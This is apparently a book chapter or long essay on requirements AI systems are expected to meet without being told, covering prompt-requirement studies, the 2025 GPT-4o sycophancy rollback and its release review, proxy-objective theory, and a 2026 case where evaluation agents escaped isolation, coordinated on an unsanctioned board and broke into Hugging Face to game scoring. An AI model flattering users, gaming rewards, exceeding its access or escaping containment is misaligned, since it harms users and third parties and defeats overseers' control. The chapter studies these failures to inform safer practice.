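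This count can miss regressions on rare requirements. The validators pass every answer to which a requirement does not apply, so the pass rate for a requirement relevant to 10% of requests can fall by at most 10 points. Even if the new model stopped meeting that requirement entirely, the drop would not count among the regressions of more than 20 points.

Updates to recent models also make performance worse on some prompts. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 instruction-following prompts, with 50 answers per prompt from each model. They counted a prompt as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and chance could not plausibly explain the fall. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the prompts became reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.3% of the prompts became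 reliably worse.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary product, since Xu and Wu deliberately chose a benchmark that the models often get only partly right. Much of the decline was also in exact formatting. In the second update, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that ignored superficial differences in format. Xu and Wu tested only stated instructions, so their experiment does not show whether unstated requirements still regress about twice as often.

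### The cost of stating everything

Writing every requirement into the prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it in 98.7% of answers on average. When a prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

Part of the loss comes from conflicts between requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the score on the other by more than 5 points. For example, an explanation of code that covers error handling and libraries is harder for a beginner to follow. But scores also fell on some requirements that don't obviously conflict with any other. Llama's score for mentioning the availability of transport fell by 63.9 points, and GPT-4o's score for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3.

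If failures were independent, an average of 85% would also mean that at most 0.85¹⁹, or about 5%, of answers met all 19 requirements. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures are nearly independent. She gave 15 models between 1 and 12 artificial constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and checked every answer with a program. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Letting the models plan first made no difference, and letting them correct themselves or try five times let them handle only one or two more constraints.

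Models can follow many more rules at once when the rules are easier. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, most of the rules require or forbid a particular word. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of answers with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, none of its answers obeyed every rule, and the other four models did so in few or none of theirs. Arranging the rules as a list, a table or prose made no reliable difference.

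The number of rules alone therefore does not determine how long a prompt can be. A model that follows all 20 rules in a prompt 75% of the time follows each rule about 98.6% of the time, if failures are independent. Stating every requirement may therefore do little harm now if the list has about 20 simple rules. It is less clear whether this holds for a travel adviser. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) acknowledges that its test contains only simple instructions that a program can check, and no if-then rules. Eliav's rules have the same limits, but conditional requirements are what developers most need to state. According to Kutomanov, a benchmark built from the long instructions of real agent applications includes conditional rules. The best model tested on it in 2025 fully followed fewer than 30% of those instructions.

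### Searching for the best set of instructions

If models meet some requirements by default and lose track of long lists, a developer might do best to state only the requirements that need stating. Yang and colleagues treat this choice as a search problem. A prompt is a list r of n zeros and ones, where a 1 means that the prompt states the requirement. The aim is to find

r* = argmax f(r), with r in {0, 1}ⁿ

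Here f(r) is the average score over all the requirements for the task, including those the prompt leaves out. Stating a requirement that the model already meets does not raise this score, and lowers it if the extra line makes the model less likely to meet another requirement.

Nineteen requirements allow 524,288 combinations, and testing each combination means generating and checking a whole set of answers. The researchers used Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next combination to try. They could test only nine prompts per search, on 30 training examples.

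They compared this with three methods that rewrite the text of the prompt. OpenAI's prompt optimizer rewrites the prompt without running it. COPRO, from the open-source toolkit DSPy, tries several versions and keeps the best, using a general score from a judge model. COPRO-R, the researchers' variant, replaces the general score with the average over all requirements. All the searches started from prompts with 19 requirements and used Llama 3.3.

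| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's optimizer | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian search | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

The Bayesian search gained 3.8 points on average and COPRO-R gained 5.8, and the paper's headline figure of 4.8 is the mean of the two. The Bayesian search also made prompts more than 40% shorter by dropping about half of the requirements, most often those about format. But both methods improved the travel adviser by less than a point, which is small compared with the differences between the starting prompts.

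It is also unclear how much the requirement-specific scores contributed. In a separate test on code explanation, the researchers let ordinary COPRO try 60 prompts, which cost as much as running COPRO-R with nine. COPRO came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R but took 2.8 times as long. A team that has already written validators can run the search for only about five dollars. The validators cost more, but the team needs them anyway to check the next model update.

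Another approach helps prompt writers notice what they have left out. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a method for working out what a prompt should include for a given type of task. It reports average improvements of 15% to 82% for users who follow the guidelines, but finds that little of the loss from incomplete prompts can be recovered without information from the user.

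### From visa reminders to safety

Yang and colleagues give a ban on suggesting dangerous activities as an example of a rare but critical requirement. It was not among the 20 travel requirements they tested, most of which concern helpfulness, tone or completeness. They therefore did not estimate how often a travel adviser suggests dangerous activities when its prompt does not mention them.

The rate could be lower than for visa reminders, because safety training discourages harmful answers and a deliberately trained default may be strong. But whether advice is dangerous depends on the circumstances, and the models did worst on conditional requirements. A beach walk, for example, is harmless in most places but deadly on a tidal flat at the wrong hour. Fine-tuning can also weaken trained refusals, so a default that is strong in one version of a model may be weak in the next.

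*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models. It uses 205 scenarios in which an AI agent operates a simulated phone or its apps and has to respect a requirement the user did not state. For instance, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. Fifty-six scenarios concern irreversible damage, and 46 concern privacy and security. The best of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2 Pro, met all the criteria in 48.3% of scenarios.

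That figure does not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised their scenarios until a model failed, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The instructions also came from users, not from a developer's prompt. Still, the scenarios show that leading models can miss unstated requirements about safety and privacy as well as style, even when the agent could have discovered them by looking around.

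Developers need to change the search for a good set of instructions before applying it to safety requirements, because its objective gives all requirements equal weight. If leaving out the ban on dangerous activities causes violations in 2% of answers, the average over 20 requirements falls by only 0.1 percentage points, so the search will drop the ban whenever doing so improves the other requirements enough to raise the overall average. A set of 30 training examples would also contain no such violations more than half the time. A developer can avoid this by keeping the safety instructions in every candidate prompt, letting the search choose among the rest, and setting a separate release condition for each safety requirement.

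Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of all known requirements, stated or not, and checking every one whenever the prompt or the model changes. Random customer requests are an inefficient way to check requirements that rarely apply. In the earlier example of risky hikes, a developer needed about 3,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing one piece of dangerous advice. A stress test containing only requests about risky activities would need about 150, because every request is relevant, but somebody has to think of the hazard before they can write the test.

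## How a release review missed sycophancy in GPT-4o

A developer can document a hazard and still have no test for it when a model is released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them against their own interest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

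The software developer Simon Willison picked out an example from Reddit. A user described a joke business selling excrement on a stick. The model called the idea genius and, according to the user, recommended putting $30,000 into it.

### A reward for pleasing answers

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, its teams often test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. Training begins with examples of ideal answers and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In simplified form, the total reward is a weighted sum:

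r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each r is a rating of the answer on one quality, such as correctness, safety or popularity with users, and each w is that rating's weight.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

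Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that pass separately can favor flattery when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives approval a weight of 0.2 and leaves 0.8 for the main signal, the frank answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size would also pass if a team tested it alone. With both changes, approval has a weight of 0.4 and the main signal 0.6, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

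Training rewarded approval, so the objective was partly at fault. But a bad objective does damage only if the resulting model passes the review.

### What each review stage measured

Offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for the model's usefulness to users. The results for the April update generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that the tests were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy.

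In the spot checks, which OpenAI also calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the new model. Nobody had listed sycophancy as something to look for. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no score to support these impressions and no rule for when such an impression should stop a release.

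OpenAI could block a release based on its safety evaluations. Most of them tested for direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone asking for dangerous instructions, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Most of these tests did not apply to a person who wants praise for a bad plan, because that person has no malicious intent. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

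The review ended with an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. This was weak evidence of quality, because the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, a more sycophantic model does better in both training and the A/B test. Testing more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this error.

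OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI was still assuming that its models were not sycophantic.

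OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good metrics because some testers felt uneasy about it. It released the update and a week later called that the wrong decision. Commenting on OpenAI's post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considered the decision the biggest mistake in the case. He also compared OpenAI's post to a good report on a service outage.

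The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a New York Times report that an internal team warned about the sycophancy of a planned update and that managers overrode the warning because engagement took priority. If that was the April update, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests, and the problem was less that a test was missing than that managers could disregard a warning.

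### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By the weekend, users were noticing excessive and inappropriate praise, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour did not meet its expectations.

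Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. Willison notes that OpenAI later ruled out the old wording as the cause, though many people had blamed it, and described the new prompt as a temporary workaround. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

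### Whether behaviour now blocks a launch

OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measurement or a tester's judgment. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

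OpenAI soon followed up by measuring sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, includes the scores. But GPT-5 launched without finished tests for two related problems, unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and poor responses to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it was still developing measurements in this area. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the new tests, which it later ran on the August version of ChatGPT's default model. In deliberately difficult conversations, that version gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental health cases. An updated version from October reached 97.6% and 92.6%.

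Even after the tests existed, OpenAI released models that did worse on them than their predecessors. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's models.

| Released model | Test | Acceptable answers, previous model | Acceptable answers, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 94.4% | 88.3% |
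| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, simulated conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI called the first two declines slight and the third statistically significant. In the third, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers during tests with real users. It promised to investigate the discrepancy.

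As in the April 2025 decision, good results from live tests outweighed a warning from elsewhere. The live test was more relevant this time because it checked for harmful answers instead of user satisfaction. But such answers are rare and A/B tests are small, so the measurements have wide error bars, as OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.1 card.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful answer and each model handles 20,000 conversations. The old model would produce about two such conversations, and a new model with three times the rate would produce about six. If the two models were equally safe, eight cases would split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time by chance. A live test of this size could easily miss a threefold increase.

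The two system cards give no score below which either model would have failed on behaviour, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's promise to consider behaviour as a reason to block a launch affects its decisions. The declines don't prove that OpenAI broke this promise, because it may have considered them and judged them acceptable. If OpenAI held back another model for its behaviour, there might be no public record of it, since system cards describe models that were released.

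OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides clearer evidence that a behavioural test can stop a deployment. It reports that the company introduced alignment evaluations that its Astra models had to pass before wider use inside OpenAI as coding agents. OpenAI added these tests because of the model's hacking skills and its ability to act alone, not because of flattery.

### Safeguards in long conversations

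OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged another weakness. The company's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

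A test with one request and one answer cannot reveal this. OpenAI's older standard test for forbidden content did not use long exchanges, and the company's recent models scored almost perfectly on it. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI was also using a harder set of conversations with many turns. In such a test, the earlier messages are fixed and often include bad answers from older models, and a grader judges only the last reply.

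OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more realistic method. Another model plays a user in distress and reacts to each reply, so the conversation can differ every time. A grader judges every reply. The August 2026 result on self-harm comes from this kind of test.

Scores for single replies can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no failures. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more conversations would have none, but the bad ones would contain more failures. A developer who wants to know how many people receive a dangerous answer has to count conversations as well as replies.

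OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

More recently, OpenAI reported about 99% acceptable responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays these figures from the Wall Street Journal, also mentions two outside studies that support an improvement since GPT-4o. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6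 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

### How developers measure sycophancy now

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy on messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores were better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

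OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes a good result on a similar test less informative, because the model may have learned to avoid what the scoring system penalises while keeping subtler forms of flattery. The GPT-5.1 card contains no sycophancy score, and the August 2026 card has no section on the subject. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but readers cannot tell from those cards whether it has returned.

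Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports figures from real use of the company's Claude models. The study sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from distinct users, about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

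The grader found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 38% of those on spirituality and 25% of those on relationships. Conversations on relationships were 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. As with the X-rays of collapsed lungs, you can't see from the average which groups the model does worst on.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users objected to its answers, compared with 9% of other conversations. Anthropic's researchers used common forms of pushback to create artificial training conversations for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. They then tested these models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each model received part of the conversation with the earlier replies presented as its own, which makes it harder to change course. In conversations about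 relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the models, so it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data. Another Claude model did the grading, and people checked only a small subset of its grades. The 9% can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.052, because the 9% is a share of ordinary guidance conversations and the 0.052 is a score on messages chosen to provoke bad answers.

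### Testers' unease and learning from use

OpenAI argues that no set of evaluations will catch everything and that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This is plausible for some of what happened. The company reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and a few testers can hardly reproduce months of conversation with a person in crisis.

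But it is a poor excuse for the April release, because OpenAI already knew about sycophancy and had written a rule against it. Ordinary users noticed the problem within days, and a small stress test with foolish business plans and one-sided accounts of quarrels would probably have exposed it.

The testers' warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI has described the launch that went wrong, but has not reported how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about half of those, blocking every update that worried them would stop many harmless ones. But a vague warning can justify a delay of a few days while someone works out what feels wrong and writes a test for it. A delay would have done little harm in this case, since the update was meant to be a subtle improvement.

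Finding a fault through use also depends on users disliking it. The April version drew complaints because its praise was absurd, but milder flattery may please people. The later version of GPT-4o still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as the fast version of GPT-5. Yet when OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, by which time a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users.

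## Limits that AI agents were assumed to respect

A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if somebody follows it, whereas an AI agent acts directly by editing files, sending messages and running programs. An agent's authorized scope is the set of systems, data and actions that people have permitted it to use, and a task description rarely states more than a small part of it. Someone who asks an agent to book a meeting room doesn't add that it should leave other people's bookings alone, stay out of their email and not force the door open. Nobody could list every such limit, so people assume that the agent will respect the ones they leave out.

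*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls violations of such unstated limits "negative side effects". In its example, a robot receives a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase whenever that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage walls, electrical sockets and much else in the room. An objective that concerns one part of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption. The paper suggests that designers really want the task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

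"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses general penalties for side effects, which would spare designers from listing everything a robot must not disturb. The simplest penalty grows with the difference between the room's present state and its original state, but a robot with this objective would also try to stop everybody else from changing the room. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, for example while carrying a heavy box. The paper also considers penalising the robot's power to influence its surroundings. Under the usual measure of such power, a button that cuts electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of influence. A robot penalised for having power might also break a vase now in order to lose the option of breaking it later.

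### Objectives that mention only some of what people value

Leaving something out of an objective does not always do harm, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when it must. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that people value, and people's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. A robot is given a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and it raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

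Their example is a system that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue (a), the quality of engagement (b), the diversity of the content (c) and the well-being of the community (d):

U = a + b + c + d, with a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only a and b in the proxy. The table shows the system's progress from an invented starting point, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

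| Stage | a and b, each | c and d, each | Proxy (a + b) | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the optimization helps, because the site was earning very little. Then utility falls while the proxy keeps rising, so a team that watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. The system settles only when c and d are both zero, because until then it can lower one of them and use the freed resources for a or b.

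A site that started with a utility of 10 would still end up better off here, at 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a loss is guaranteed under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u). Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, there is a minimum value of that attribute low enough that the optimization leaves people below that level of utility. This holds for any choice of proxy attributes and any optimization method.

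The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops. An agent that stops after a moderate amount of work may end up near the best row of the table, so the result is a warning about agents that keep working as much as about omissions.

Letting people change the proxy along the way can prevent the loss. At regular intervals, they list the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource:

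(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of attribute i and C measures the resources used. In the example this equals 1/(2sᵢ), which is 0.5 for a and b at the start and about 0.07 for c and d, so the designers' first choice was right, but they should switch to c and d once a and b pass 5. The guarantee holds only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. If the robot may waste resources freely, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off at once.

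A proxy can also fail because of a small error rather than an omission. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. Reaching the final goal earns 20 times as much, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. The policy with the best average reward therefore stays at the intermediate state forever.

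### The written objective as evidence

Designers could instead build a robot that doesn't take its objective literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward she intended. They assume she chose the written reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. She doesn't have to be able to state the true reward, which the follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes as something the designer knows implicitly.

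Let φ(ξ) be a list of features of a path ξ, such as the number of steps on grass. The reward for the path is wᵀφ(ξ), which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The designer's true weights are w*, but she writes down w̃ while thinking of a training environment M̃. The probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)])

Here π is the distribution of paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, so the expectation is how good those paths are, judged by w*. The number β is high if the designer is good at writing rewards. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior, its initial belief about w*, to work out which true rewards are plausible.

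In the paper's example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training environment, M̃, contains nothing else, so she never thinks of lava and gives it no penalty. If lava lies between the robot and the target after deployment, a robot that follows the written reward drives straight through it. In the formula, the true lava weight is multiplied by zero because no path in M̃ touches lava, so it has no effect on the likelihood. Alice would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so a robot that uses the formula can't infer from her reward which it is.

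Suppose that reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A route across one cell of lava takes four steps and a detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of 0 and −6.

| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava costs 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average still crosses, while one that compares the worst cases, 0 for crossing and 2 for the detour, takes the detour. Uncertainty alone is not enough to make the robot take the detour, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with this kind of risk-averse planning.

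"Inverse Reward Design" tested a method that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The tests used small grid maps, where lava covered none of the training map and 5% of the test map. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward, even when they had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the robot that followed the written reward. The robot that used the method had only the classifier's labels to reason from, which made it harder to work out the plausible rewards and how uncertain they were.

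The maps were simple, and the method works only if the true reward is close to one of the candidates the robot considers. Risk-averse planning also makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually have to ask their designers follow-up questions.

### How far the argument applies to language models

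Alice's robot has no information about lava except what her reward implies, whereas a language model has been trained on many passages about lava, vases and stolen passwords before anyone gives it a task. Language models also often meet requirements that their prompts leave out. The original argument, that an agent can't take account of something nobody told it, is therefore much weaker for agents built on language models.

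An AI agent that knows a limit may still cross it for two reasons. First, developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, and the reward often depends on whether the agent produced the right result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent achieved it. Training on such a reward can teach a model to disregard limits it knows. Second, the model may wrongly conclude that a limit doesn't apply to its situation. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide evidence on both.

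### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model escaped the isolated test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

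OpenAI assumed that its test environment would keep agents away from the internet and from one another. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, would have depended on that isolation, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that its products use. OpenAI also assumed that the tasks could be solved. According to its technical report on the incident, no model has ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

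ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Even the lower figure would be about 270 tasks, roughly 70 more than the number that no model has solved. Unless the estimate is too high, models must have solved about 70 of the impossible tasks in some unintended way.

METR found that the instructions did state the limit on method, telling agents to use only the specified weakness and warning that any other approach would fail. But as METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test scored only the outcome and didn't check how an agent got its answer. The agents wrongly expected such a check. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online.

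METR read about 1,300 transcripts. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they expected it to help the group. This contradicts earlier reports, which suggested that the agents hadn't understood what they were doing. A July article in Fortune (2026), for example, had the heading "the AI didn’t know it was hacking".

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and worried that it described the agents too charitably. That bias would probably cause METR to miss signs that agents knew they were doing wrong, so it is unlikely to explain why METR found so many.

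OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model if the reward leaves out the integrity of the surrounding system. Their point about persistence also fits, since OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but not an experimental result, because it was assembled afterwards from models' reviews of old training records.

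The warning signs began more than two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent stuck on an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails |
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not be stopped |
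| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect the intrusion with its own agents, and it stops ExploitGym |

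OpenAI made the connection 73 days after the first attempt and about eight weeks after its own team saw agents online. By then, Hugging Face had announced the break-in. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board.

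The repairs of 5 and 6 July addressed the weaknesses that agents had used, but OpenAI still assumed that agents wouldn't look for another way out. Agents found one a day after the tests resumed. They also moved too fast for supervisors to change the agents' objectives along the way. At Hugging Face, they went from running their first code to administrator-level access in under 13 hours, while OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents as the likely cause.

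On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut its research agents off from outside networks. It also blocked their access to the shared service they had misused, and later removed that service from the research environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model. Its longer-term plan includes several independent layers of isolation, automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. OpenAI also wrote an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. Until then, it had not measured this for ExploitGym and had expected models not to do it.

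### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Three organisations were affected. Someone reading runs at random would need to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, so occasional spot checks were unlikely to find any.

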